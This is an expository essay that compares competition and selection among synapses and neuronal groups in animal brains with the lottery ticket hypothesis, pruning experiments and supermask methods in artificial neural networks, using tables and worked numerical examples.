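In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found evidence of competition in the brain itself. In a normal cat, about 80 percent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. Wiesel and Hubel sewed one of a kitten's eyelids shut for the first months of its life. When they reopened the eye, the kitten could not see with it, although the eye was healthy. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, over 98 percent of the cortical cells they recorded did not respond to that eye.

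The open eye's connections appear to have displaced those of the closed eye. If the closed eye's connections had withered only because it sent no useful signals, closing both eyes should leave cells that respond to neither. But when Wiesel and Hubel closed both eyes from birth, more than half the cells still responded to both. Closing an eye harmed its connections far more when the other eye was open.

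Wiesel (1981) explains in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that he and Hubel sewed shut both eyes of the comparison kittens because raising kittens in total darkness was difficult. Garson describes these kittens as raised in the dark, but closed lids let in some light, though no shapes. Wiesel adds that closing one eye changes the cortex more than closing both or keeping the animal in the dark, so the argument works with either comparison.

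Disuse still does some harm. In monkeys whose eyes were both kept closed for a few weeks, cells responded briskly, but very few responded to both eyes. After many months, a considerable fraction responded sluggishly or not at all.

The neuroanatomist Ray Guillery separated the effects of disuse from those of competition within a single animal. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through a relay station, the lateral geniculate nucleus. In kittens with one eye closed, the relay cells for that eye shrank, except those serving the edge of the visual field, which the other eye cannot see. Guillery then destroyed a small patch of the retina in the open eye. Relay cells for the matching part of the closed eye stayed normal in size, while those around them shrank. All these cells had been deprived of normal vision, but only those facing competition from the open eye's cells shrank.

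Wiesel and Hubel also reversed the outcome. They closed a monkey's right eye two days after birth, then opened it at three weeks and closed the left eye. Eight months later, nearly all the cells they recorded responded only to the right eye, which would have influenced very few cells at the time of the switch. The same switch at one year had no effect. This kind of competition happens mostly during a critical period early in life, which lasts three to four months in cats.

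Whether a connection from one eye lasts can depend on cooperation with the other eye's connections as well as competition. Cutting an eye muscle gives an animal a squint, so both eyes still see but rarely send matching signals. In monkeys with an early squint, most cells came to respond to only one eye. Wiesel suggests that the weaker input to a cell normally survives because it is active when the stronger input makes the cell fire.

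It is less certain what connections compete for in the cortex than at the muscle. One candidate is a neurotrophic factor released by the target cells. When researchers flooded the cortex with it, the separate bands of cells that normally serve each eye did not form. When they removed it, the connections from both eyes decayed. Both results make sense if the connections need the factor and normally compete for a limited supply.

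Newer experiments have measured the loss more directly. Zhou, Lai and Gan (2017), in *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex*, watched dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which neurons receive many of their synapses. Closing one eye of a four-week-old mouse for three days increased spine loss, but closing both did not. Average spine size fell when one eye was closed and rose when both were.

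However, a connection can gain or lose influence without a matching change in its branches. In *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses but Not the Morphology of Geniculocortical Axons in Amblyopic Cat* (2021), cats spent time in the dark after having had one eye closed. Their cortex regained responses to that eye, but the axons that served it remained retracted. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) stresses that a cell's preference for one eye is a matter of degree. "Retention" of a connection in the brain therefore has to include its strength as well as its physical presence.

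### Growth without rivals

Experience can also change the brain through neural construction, in which connections grow or strengthen as they are used, with no selection among rivals. Donald Hebb's 1949 theory of learning is the classic example. He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them changes so that this becomes more likely. He suggested that the end of the first neuron's axon might grow to cover more of the second neuron. This doesn't require any other connection to weaken.

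Dale Purves in 1994, and Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski in 1997, argued that most of the brain's connections develop in roughly this way, by growing in response to activity. Such growth mostly produces connections that the brain is likely to use, so there is less to eliminate than if growth were random. They accept that elimination removes some errors of growth, but they give it a smaller role than Changeux does.

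Purves and his colleagues also pointed out that the number of synapses in the human brain rises from birth to puberty. This rules out the simplest version of neural selection, in which one burst of growth is followed by a long period of elimination, because the number would then fall. But supporters of the theory think that growth and elimination alternate, so the total could rise even if each round removed many synapses.

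Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker found both selection and construction in the same kittens in 1993. Within a week after they closed one eye, the axons serving it were shorter and had fewer branches than those serving the open eye, as neural selection would predict. But the open eye's axons were also longer and had more branches than those of a normal kitten, so they had added to what they started with. Wiesel had drawn a similar conclusion from monkeys. When he closed one eye after the two eyes' connections had separated, the open eye's territory still expanded, so its axons must have grown back into areas they had already left.

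This makes it hard to describe the result as the survival of certain connections. The open eye's axons lasted and won the competition, but they kept growing throughout, and many of their branches did not exist when it began.

According to Garson, neural selection can create new functions, whereas construction at best amplifies existing ones. When use strengthens a synapse, the synapse becomes more active, which strengthens it further. This feedback resembles Boorse's leaking hose. If such feedback were enough to give something a function, the connections involved in an epileptic seizure might have the function of causing seizures.

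Oddly, this distinction means that two synapses might do the same work equally well, but only one might have gained a function through selection, because it had a rival and the other grew where it was needed. Garson also accepts that a structure may derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, which can soften this consequence. But on his theory, a synapse that became strong because it was useful did not necessarily gain a function through selection.

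Whether a change counts as selection or construction can also depend on the level considered. Garson imagines two neurons, one of which forms new synapses more readily. Having more synapses may help that neuron survive, but it doesn't make any one synapse last longer. The neurons might therefore undergo selection even though their synapses do not. Similarly, drug-taking may displace a person's other habits because it is rewarding. Garson thinks this would give drug-taking a function even if every underlying change in the synapses were construction.

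### Is every theory of learning a theory of selection?

Francis Crick thought that neural selection was a nearly empty idea. In 1989 he wrote that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection", and he said the same of "almost all theories of neural nets". Any theory of how the brain's wiring matures has to explain why some synapses strengthen and others weaken. If that counts as selection, calling learning "selection" adds nothing.

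If true, the charge would be serious for Garson, because nearly everything a group of neurons does might then count as its function.

He replies with an example of four neurons. Neuron A connects to C, and neuron B connects to D. A and C often fire together, so their connection strengthens, while B and D do not, so theirs weakens. Neither synapse affected the other's chances, and the result would be the same if they were in different people's brains, so they do not belong to the same population. The changes are therefore construction in one place and decay in another rather than selection.

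The example counters Crick's charge as he stated it, because it describes a way of learning that is not selection. It also shows how much Garson's theory depends on the idea of a population. Someone who measured only the strengths of the two synapses would see one rise and the other fall whether or not the synapses were competing. To tell the difference, a researcher has to interfere with one synapse and see what happens to the other, as Turney and Lichtman did with their laser.

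The reply does not show that selection is rare. Many computer models of the cortex keep the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If activity adds 0.25 to the first, the model multiplies every strength by 0.8 to bring the total from 1.25 back to 1. The strengths are now 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, so the second and third inputs have weakened only because the first got stronger.

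If real neurons widely follow such a rule through competition between their synapses, synaptic selection is very common. Garson considers this possible but says nobody knows how common neural selection is compared with construction. If selection is that common, Crick's claim might be roughly true of brains, but that would be a discovery, not a matter of definition.

### Edelman's groups and the problem of copying

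Gerald Edelman worked on antibodies before he turned to the brain, and his theory of neuronal group selection, which he called "neural Darwinism", resembles clonal selection most closely. He proposed that the brain begins with a large repertoire of neuronal groups, each containing 50 to 10,000 neurons. Several groups with different internal wiring respond in varying degrees to the same stimulus, and the connections within the group that responds best become stronger than those in the other groups.

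Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, object to the name because neuronal groups do not replicate. They use the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, under which a unit of evolution must multiply, its offspring must resemble it, and inheritance must sometimes be inexact so that new variants appear. A group of neurons may grow stronger, but it does not produce a second group with the same wiring.

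They nevertheless accept that Edelman's theory describes selection in a broader sense, which they take from George Price. The Price equation divides the change in a group's average trait into two parts. If the members' strengths average 1, it reads:

change in average trait = covariance of strength and trait + average of (strength × change in each member's trait)

The covariance measures how strongly members with a higher value of the trait tend to end up stronger. For example, four neuronal groups might respond to a stimulus with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.5. Experience then changes their strengths from 1 each to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Weighted by strength, the average score becomes (0.4 + 1.6 + 3.6 + 6.4)/4 = 3. No group's own score has changed, so the whole increase of 0.5 comes from the covariance, the part due to selection.

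Now suppose that all four groups keep a strength of 1, but each rewires itself so that its score rises by 0.5. The average is again 3, but no group has gained strength relative to the others, so the covariance is zero and the whole improvement comes from the other part of the equation. A real process may include both kinds of change.

Fernando and colleagues use the equation to interpret another of Crick's criticisms. In Edelman's simulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch, a confused mass of connections gradually turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change was too extreme to count as selection of groups, since the groups did not exist at the start. He suggested calling it "group formation", though he accepted that the simulation showed selection of synapses. Fernando and colleagues concede the difficulty but reply that selection among the groups can begin once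 they have solidified.

Crick's criticism is more damaging than the lack of copying for explaining where a neuronal group came from. Garson's theory does not require groups to replicate, but it does require them to exist before selection can favor one over another. The evidence that they do is weak. Garson knows of no well-documented case of neuronal group selection, and Edelman defended his theory of it with evidence about individual synapses.

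### Variety, competition, copying and new variation

The table compares the processes. The entries for neuronal groups describe Edelman's theory, not established facts about the brain.

| Process | Variety before selection | Competition | Copying | Renewed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clonal selection | Yes, from random joining of gene segments | Yes, for antigen and helper signals | Yes, when cells divide | Yes, from mutations in the copies |
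| Synapse elimination | Yes, from surplus growth | Yes, for sites and perhaps neurotrophic factors | No | Yes, if new synapses grow between rounds |
| Neuronal group selection | Yes in theory, but Crick doubted it | Yes, in theory | No | Possible, as connections change |
| Neural construction | Not needed | Not needed | No | New connections grow with use |

A mutated B cell inherits nearly all of a successful antibody and changes a small part of it, so improvements can accumulate over many rounds. A new synapse that grows at random, however, inherits nothing from the synapses that survived the last round, though it may benefit from joining a brain they have already shaped.

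In *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017) propose that the brain might achieve cumulative selection by copying patterns of activity instead of connections. In their computer model, 20 small networks each respond to an input with a pattern of firing. The model selects the best pattern and copies it with slight errors. The copies serve as the next input and are also used to train some of the networks. Over repeated rounds, the networks can arrive at a pattern that none of them had stored at the start. The model shows that components resembling known parts of the brain could support such a process, but it is still a hypothesis that any real brain works this way.

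## Winning tickets: sparse subnetworks that train well alone

Engineers can often remove 90 percent of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate, provided they train it a little more afterwards. This process, called pruning, reduces the memory and computation the network needs. The usual explanation for training the large network first was that sparse networks learn badly when trained from the beginning.

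Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a pruned network could learn well from the start if its remaining weights were reset to the random values they had before training. Much of the appeal of describing training as selection among subnetworks comes from this finding, but it supports that description less directly than it seems to.

### The hypothesis

The exact form of the lottery ticket hypothesis specifies how fast a subnetwork must train alone and how accurate it must become. Let θ₀ be the list of the full network's random starting weights and m a mask. The subnetwork's starting weights are m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask.

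Suppose the full network, starting from θ₀, reaches its lowest loss on a set of held-out examples after j steps, and has an accuracy of a on a separate test at that point. The subnetwork, starting from m ⊙ θ₀, reaches its own lowest loss after j′ steps, with an accuracy of a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask for which:

- j′ ≤ j, so the subnetwork learns at least as fast;
- a′ ≥ a, so it is at least as accurate;
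- m has far fewer ones than the network has weights.

A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a winning ticket. Its mask stays fixed while it trains, so the removed weights remain at zero.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists. Even a small network has far too many possible masks to test each one, so Frankle and Carbin needed a way to find a good one.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

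Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, has five steps.

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, such as 20 percent, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the smaller network until few enough weights remain.

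Suppose one weight grows from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, while another shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05. Pruning by final magnitude removes the second weight, although it started out much larger, and keeps the first, which is then reset to 0.1.

Each round removes 20 percent of what is left, not of the original total, so the share remaining after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. For a network with 1,000 weights, this gives:

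| Round | Weights removed in this round | Weights left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| 2 | 160 | 640 | 64% |
| 3 | 128 | 512 | 51.2% |
| 7 | 52 | 210 | 21.0% |
| 10 | 27 | 107 | 10.7% |
| 15 | 9 | 35 | 3.5% |

Frankle and Carbin report results for tickets with 51.3, 21.1 and 3.6 percent of the weights, which correspond to rounds 3, 7 and 15. These percentages are slightly higher than those in the table because Frankle and Carbin pruned the connections to the network's outputs at half the normal rate. Finding the smallest of these tickets took 15 complete training runs.

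### Ticket sizes, accuracy and speed

Their simplest network, Lenet, learned to recognize handwritten digits. Three others, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, learned to sort the small color photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The table gives each network's best results and the size of the ticket that achieved them. Speed here means how few steps the network took to reach its lowest loss on held-out examples.

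| Network | Weights | Greatest speed relative to full network | Greatest gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21% ticket) | 0.3 points (13.5% ticket) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8% ticket) | 3.4 points (4.6% ticket) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2% ticket) | 3.5 points (11.1% ticket) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1% ticket) | 3.3 points (26.4% ticket) |

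Lenet's tickets did at least as well as the full network until about 3.6 percent of the weights (roughly 9,500) remained. The other three networks' tickets stayed more accurate than the full networks until about 2 percent of the weights remained.

To test whether the starting weights mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random weights. With 21 percent of Lenet's weights left, the ticket with its original weights reached its lowest loss 2.5 times faster than the one with new weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. With new weights, accuracy fell below the full network's at about this size, but with the original weights it didn't until only 2.9 percent were left.

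However, the mask had some value of its own. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, moderately pruned networks with new random weights matched or slightly exceeded the full network's accuracy.

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights did. This is partly expected, because their method keeps weights that end far from zero, but it still counts against the idea that the original weights have an advantage because they start close to their trained values.

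### Existence, starting weights and the conjecture

The experiments above are evidence that winning tickets exist and that their starting weights matter, at least in small networks. A third claim, that ordinary training finds these tickets, needs separate evidence.

The lottery ticket conjecture is the claim that ordinary training finds winning tickets. Frankle and Carbin suggest that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork inside the full network. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a large network contains more subnetworks and is more likely to contain a good one. They call the conjecture "untested" and acknowledge that their experiments do not show it to be true.

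Interpreting training as selection requires the conjecture, because premise 2 of the argument is that training keeps or strengthens some subnetworks and lets others fade. Even if a subnetwork could have learned the task alone, it might have played no special part when the full network learned it. The full network might have spread the work over most of its weights, or built a solution that no small subnetwork was close to at the start.

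Turney and Lichtman's laser experiments have a similar limitation. The weaker axon could hold a junction once its rival was gone, but it would more often have lost if the rival had stayed. Training a ticket alone also removes everything that might have competed with it, so the result is evidence only of what the subnetwork can do without the other weights.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) suggests that, where researchers have observed winning tickets, training resembles "identification of a pre-existing subnetwork", as the selection reading requires. It presents this as an observed regularity, not a theorem, and notes that the evidence for tickets depends on the type of network. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, however, pruning identified the subnetwork, after training had finished.

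### Fresh weights at different learning rates

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) soon challenged the claim that starting weights matter. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, they found that many pruned networks did just as well with fresh random weights. They traced the disagreement with Frankle and Carbin largely to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

In one test, Liu and colleagues removed 80 percent of the weights of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. At a learning rate of 0.1, which is standard for such networks, the pruned network reached 93.74 percent accuracy when trained from its original starting weights and 93.72 percent from fresh ones. At a rate of 0.01, the figures were 92.75 and 92.07 percent. The original weights helped only at the lower rate, which produced less accurate networks. When they removed whole groups of weights instead of individual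 ones, the original weights did not help at either rate.

Frankle and Carbin had also failed to find tickets in their deeper networks at the standard learning rate. When they raised the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, they found tickets in a version of VGG with as little as 1.5 percent of its weights left. They accept that new random weights are good enough after moderate pruning, but think that the original weights matter once very few remain. The learning rate plausibly has this effect because large early steps quickly move the weights away from their starting values, so those values make less difference.

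In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) asked which aspect of the starting weights mattered. Using the same small networks as Frankle and Carbin, they drew new weights but gave each one the same sign, positive or negative, as the original. These networks trained about as well as the original tickets, as did networks in which all the remaining weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign. Networks without the original signs did worse.

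A winning ticket in these networks therefore needs a suitable pattern of positive and negative weights, but not specific values. This still supports premise 1, which requires subnetworks to differ in what they compute or can learn.

### Resetting to an early training step

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that the original method fails in deeper networks with standard settings. The heavily pruned networks were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the full networks and no more accurate than networks with the same masks and new random weights.

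However, the method worked when the researchers reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their values before training. The table shows how far each pruned network fell short of the full network after a reset to the start, and how much training it needed before it became stable. It also began to match the full network at roughly that point. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, in 1,000 classes.

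| Network | Dataset | Shortfall after reset to the start | Training needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% (500 steps) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% (1,000 steps) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% |

"Stable" here means that random variation in training, such as the order of the examples, no longer much affects where the network ends up. To test this, the researchers made two copies of a network and trained them on the same examples in different random orders. They then blended the copies' trained weights in various proportions. For instance, a weight that was 0.4 in one copy and 0.8 in the other became 0.6 in the halfway blend. They counted the network as stable if the blends made hardly any more errors than the copies, which suggests that both copies had reached the same region of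 good solutions.

At the most extreme levels of pruning studied, pruned networks matched the full network only when they were stable. LeNet's tickets were stable from the start, which may explain why the original method worked on it. This is a correlation, so stability may not be what makes a pruned network train well.

Frankle and colleagues replace the term "winning ticket" with "matching" subnetwork for subnetworks that need some training first, because the weights are no longer random. Paul, Larsen and colleagues state in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) that such subnetworks are "not known to exist in general at random initialization". One search method's failure to find them there does not rule them out, since the hypothesis is only that a good mask exists.

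The early training can be very short. For ResNet-20, 400 steps were enough, or 200 if the network trained only on the easiest examples. A small part of the dataset was enough if the network trained on it repeatedly.

These results count against Erden's description of training, in which random initialization supplies all the variation. A defender of premise 1 could reply that the variety among subnetworks develops during the first few hundred steps and selection begins afterwards, just as synapses have to grow before they can compete. But in Changeux's theory that early growth is mostly random, whereas gradient descent reduces the loss from the first step. If the early steps create the subnetworks that later succeed, gradient descent has already shaped part of their structure for the task, and selection explains only what happens afterwards.

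### What a mask encodes

Iterative magnitude pruning chooses a mask at the end of training and applies it near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated what information the mask carries back.

Their answer is easiest to picture for a network with two weights. Each pair of weight values is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the network's error. The good solutions lie in a valley. A mask that removes the second weight confines the network to the line where that weight is zero, and the mask is useful if that line crosses the valley.

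In a real network, the map has as many dimensions as there are weights, and each round of pruning confines the network to a slice with fewer dimensions. Paul and colleagues found that when a round of heavy pruning succeeded, training led back to the same connected region of good solutions as in the previous round. When it failed, a barrier of higher error separated the new solution from the old one. A successful mask therefore identifies a slice that crosses a region the network has already reached.

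This means the mask contains information about the solution. Nobody found the ticket by looking only at the starting weights, so its success is weak evidence that those weights already distinguished it from other subnetworks.

Tickets also tend to relearn the solution they came from. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) attributes this finding to Evci and colleagues (2022) and reports the same pattern. Adnan, Jain and colleagues trained one ticket five times, with the examples in a different order each time. On average, two of the resulting networks gave different answers for 3.5 percent of the test images, compared with 9.3 percent for networks trained and pruned independently.

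It is not surprising that the surviving weights ended up in much the same place, because the mask came from the original solution and the weights were reset to a point on the path that had led to it. The result is therefore weak evidence for the view, which a supporter of the selection reading might hold, that the solution was latent in the ticket all along.

Paul and colleagues found that the full network and the sparsest successful ticket did not always share a connected region. Adnan and colleagues attribute such barriers to the way blending two networks reduces the variation in their units' activity. After they corrected for this, the barrier between the ticket and the full network was small. This brings the evidence a little closer to the conjecture, because the two seem to arrive at related solutions, but it does not show that the ticket's weights were mainly responsible for the full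 network's performance.

Their main experiment was a new version of the fresh-weights control. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks might therefore learn similar solutions with their units in different orders. A mask from one would then remove the wrong weights from the other.

To correct for this, Adnan and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, matched units that responded similarly to the training images, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. They tested this method on a ResNet-20 with 16 times the normal width and 3 percent of its weights left. After a reset to an early point in training, the original ticket was 96.1 percent accurate. The second network reached 95.1 percent with the original mask and 95.9 percent with the rearranged one.

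The rearranged mask closed much less of the gap in networks of normal width and on ImageNet, perhaps because the units were harder to match. It made little difference when the researchers reset the weights to their values at the very start of training. Even so, the experiment suggests that a ticket's own weights seemed special partly because the mask fit them. A different random start can work almost as well once the mask fits it. The information still came from training, since the researchers had to train both networks before they could match their units.

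### Selection by the experimenter

Iterative magnitude pruning looks a lot like selection. The weights vary in magnitude, and each round removes the smallest fifth of those remaining and keeps the rest for the next round. Whether a weight survives also depends on the other weights, because enough of them must be smaller.

But the experimenter creates all of these features. Ordinary training has no cutoff that keeps only the largest 80 percent of weights, and it doesn't reset the remaining weights to their starting values. If surviving the experimenter's pruning gave a subnetwork a function, it would do so the way a breeder's choices might give a trait a function. It would not follow that circuits in unpruned networks have functions too.

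Which subnetwork survives also depends on the rule for deciding which weights to keep. Zhou and colleagues compared several rules and found that keeping the weights that had grown the most in size worked as well as keeping those that ended up largest, and sometimes better. If two rules pick different subnetworks from the same trained network and both subnetworks train well, it is unclear which subnetwork ordinary training is supposed to have selected.

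The smallest tickets are especially far from what one ordinary training run produces. Paul and colleagues found that a main purpose of retraining between pruning rounds is to produce new small weights, which the next round can remove. The mask of a 3.6 percent ticket therefore reflects a series of training runs on ever smaller networks, since the first run alone did not make all the other weights negligible.

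Pruning uses real differences between weights that training produced. Frankle and Carbin also tried removing all the unwanted weights at once, after a single training run. For Lenet, the resulting tickets learned faster than the full network when they kept between about 18 and 68 percent of the weights. One training run was therefore enough to identify a moderately small ticket.

Zhou and colleagues found further evidence of such sorting. When they froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead of setting them to zero, the networks usually did worse. They then set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero during training, and froze the rest at their starting values. These networks did as well as the original tickets, or better. Setting weights to zero seems to help mainly because it completes a change that training had begun. They conclude that masking is itself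 a kind of training, and they found masks that make an untrained network perform far better than chance.

This gives some support to premise 2, because individual weights fade during ordinary training and their fading is useful. But the premise is about subnetworks, and many of a subnetwork's weights can grow without the subnetwork being kept as a unit.

### Finding tickets without pruning by size

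If masks came only from the weights' final sizes, it would be hard to separate a ticket's own merits from information about the finished solution. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) instead train the full network briefly and then hold its weights fixed. They give each weight a probability of staying in the network and use gradient descent to adjust these probabilities until the sparse network's outputs are close to the full network's. The weights with the highest probabilities form the ticket.

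With 1.4 percent of ResNet-20's weights left, the new method's tickets were 80.3 percent accurate after training. Iterative pruning with an early reset gave 80.9 percent but took almost ten times as much computation. With 0.7 percent left, the new method was more accurate, with 74.0 percent against 68.3 percent. None of these subnetworks are winning tickets in the strict sense, because they don't match the full network's accuracy of about 92 percent.

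Faster methods that score each weight separately do much worse. Shuffling their masks within each layer makes little difference, which suggests that they keep a good number of weights in each layer but not the right ones. Arora and Teuscher attribute this to the separate scoring, because a weight's usefulness depends on which others remain.

These results show that a search designed to choose among masks can find a fairly good subnetwork early in training, without information about which weights will end up large. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights and includes no such search, so the results do not show that ordinary training makes the same choice.

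### Language models

Researchers have also found trainable subnetworks in language models. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes studies of LSTMs, an older type of network, and of Transformers, the type behind current large language models. In some Transformers, subnetworks that started from suitable early weights performed nearly as well as the full model.

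Two studies in the survey looked at BERT, an early Transformer that learns general patterns from a large body of text before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. Both found subnetworks that could match the full model. In one, even the worst subnetworks the researchers tried learned reasonably well, which suggests that most of BERT's weights were useful.

The weights of these subnetworks came from the general training, not from random initialization. The subnetworks are evidence that a trained language model has more weights than it needs to learn a further task, but they provide little evidence about whether its original training selected a subnetwork that was present at the start.

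A direct test on a large language model is difficult because it requires so much compute. Fifteen rounds of the original procedure would increase Llama-3 8B's training from 15 trillion tokens to 225 trillion. Large language models may also be less likely to contain very small winning tickets, because they are less clearly overparameterized.

### Watching ordinary training in a toy network

The most direct evidence on the conjecture comes from a much simpler setting. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". They could calculate each variable's effective weight in each unit, which let them follow the parts of a solution from random initialization to the end of ordinary training.

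A unit can detect the first clause if its effective weights for A, B, C and D are all positive. With random signs, all four are positive one time in 16 and exactly one is wrong four times in 16, so many units start with only one wrong sign. Units that count as evidence against the formula use a different pattern of signs, which can also arise by chance.

In one set of networks with 32 units, 39 percent of the places where a unit could encode a clause were at most one step from a usable pattern before training. Among the places that held a finished pattern after training, 59 percent had started that close. Training therefore favored places that started close to a usable pattern, but about two-fifths of the finished patterns developed in places that started farther away.

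Many promising places also failed to develop a finished pattern. This happened most often on crowded units, which had the beginnings of patterns for several clauses. Bebchuk and Shavit interpret this as competition, because patterns on the same unit can interfere with one another. The link between crowding and failure is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of competition than destroying one axon and watching its neighbor spread.

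Even here, selection explains only part of the result. Bebchuk and Shavit warn against describing a ticket as "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights". Training has to correct the near misses before they work. It also sometimes places the pattern for a clause on a different unit from the one that seemed likely to carry it, and this happens often when a pruned network is retrained. The two networks then share a type of pattern, not a particular set of weights that lasted. Differential retention requires the particular thing to last, so patterns that move fit Garson's theory less well than those that grow from a near miss in the same place.

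## Subnetworks that work before any weight is trained

The winning tickets that Frankle and Carbin found learn well from their starting weights, but they still need training. The immune system selects antibodies that already bind to their antigens, so a closer counterpart would be a subnetwork that already performs the task with its random starting weights.

Researchers found such subnetworks in 2019, and by 2020 others had proved that a large enough random network almost certainly contains them. These results are the best evidence for premise 1, that a large network contains many different subnetworks at the start of training. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training selects any of those subnetworks.

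### Learning a mask and leaving the weights alone

Zhou and colleagues discovered these subnetworks while studying winning tickets. They trained a network, made a mask that kept the weights that ended up largest, and applied it to the same network's initial weights. Without a mask, the untrained network recognized about 10 percent of handwritten digits, no better than chance. With the mask, it recognized nearly 40 percent. A mask that favored large final weights whose sign had not changed during training raised this to 80 percent. They called any mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance a supermask.

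These masks contained information from training the same network's weights. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues froze the starting weights and learned a mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network. At each step, they drew a mask using these probabilities, measured the loss, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. The resulting networks correctly classified 95.3 percent of the digits and 65.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

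Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random draws made learning unstable, because a large network would probably never use the same mask twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and always uses the highest-scoring weights in each layer, such as the top 30 percent. It then updates the scores:

new score = old score − learning rate × slope for the weight × the weight

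Ordinary training would use this slope to change the weight. Edge-popup also updates the scores of weights outside the mask, so these weights can return to it.

The network in the earlier example has a single weight, an input of 2 and a correct output of 3. If the weight is 0.5, the slope is −8, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the score rises by 0.4. If the weight is −0.5, the slope is −16 and the score falls by 0.8. In general, a score rises when ordinary training would move the weight away from zero and falls when it would move the weight toward zero, so the two methods use the same information. But ordinary training would change the weight of −0.5 to 1.1, while edge-popup can only leave it out.

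Edge-popup also worked on ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30 percent of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, about 20.6 million, and reached 73.3 percent accuracy. This matched a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, but fell short of the 78.1 percent reached by training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50. The starting weights in each layer all had the same magnitude, and only their signs were random. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, accuracy was 68 percent.

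On CIFAR-10, wider random networks contained more accurate subnetworks, even when they kept the same number of weights. The improvement therefore came from having more weights to choose from, as expected if the method works by selection. Keeping 30 to 70 percent of the weights worked best. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is greatest when the mask keeps half of the weights.

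### Choosing among several values

Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, gave each connection several fixed random values, each with a score, instead of removing weights. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, and each connection uses its highest-scoring value. Each connection is like a reel in a slot machine, with the random values as its symbols.

With one random value per connection, the networks performed no better than chance. With two, Conv-6 reached 85.1 percent on CIFAR-10, and with eight it was more accurate than the same network with trained weights. VGG-19, a larger network, reached about 91 percent with eight values, compared with 92.6 percent after ordinary training. Each connection can use only one value at a time, much as each muscle fiber can keep only one axon.

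The table compares the accuracy of the three methods. Lenet sorted digits and the other networks sorted CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Method | Lenet | Conv-2 | Conv-4 | Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned supermask | 98.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| Edge-popup | Not reported | 77.7% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Slot machine | 98.2% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| Trained weights | 97.7% | 69.2% | 75.4% | 78.3% |

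The supermask results include two later improvements, which give all the weights in a layer the same size and scale them up to compensate for the missing ones. The figures for trained weights come from Zhou and colleagues, and other training settings give better results. In Aladago and Torresani's experiments, for instance, the trained Conv-4 was slightly more accurate than the slot machine. The table therefore shows that choosing weights can work about as well as adjusting them in small networks, but it doesn't show that choosing works better.

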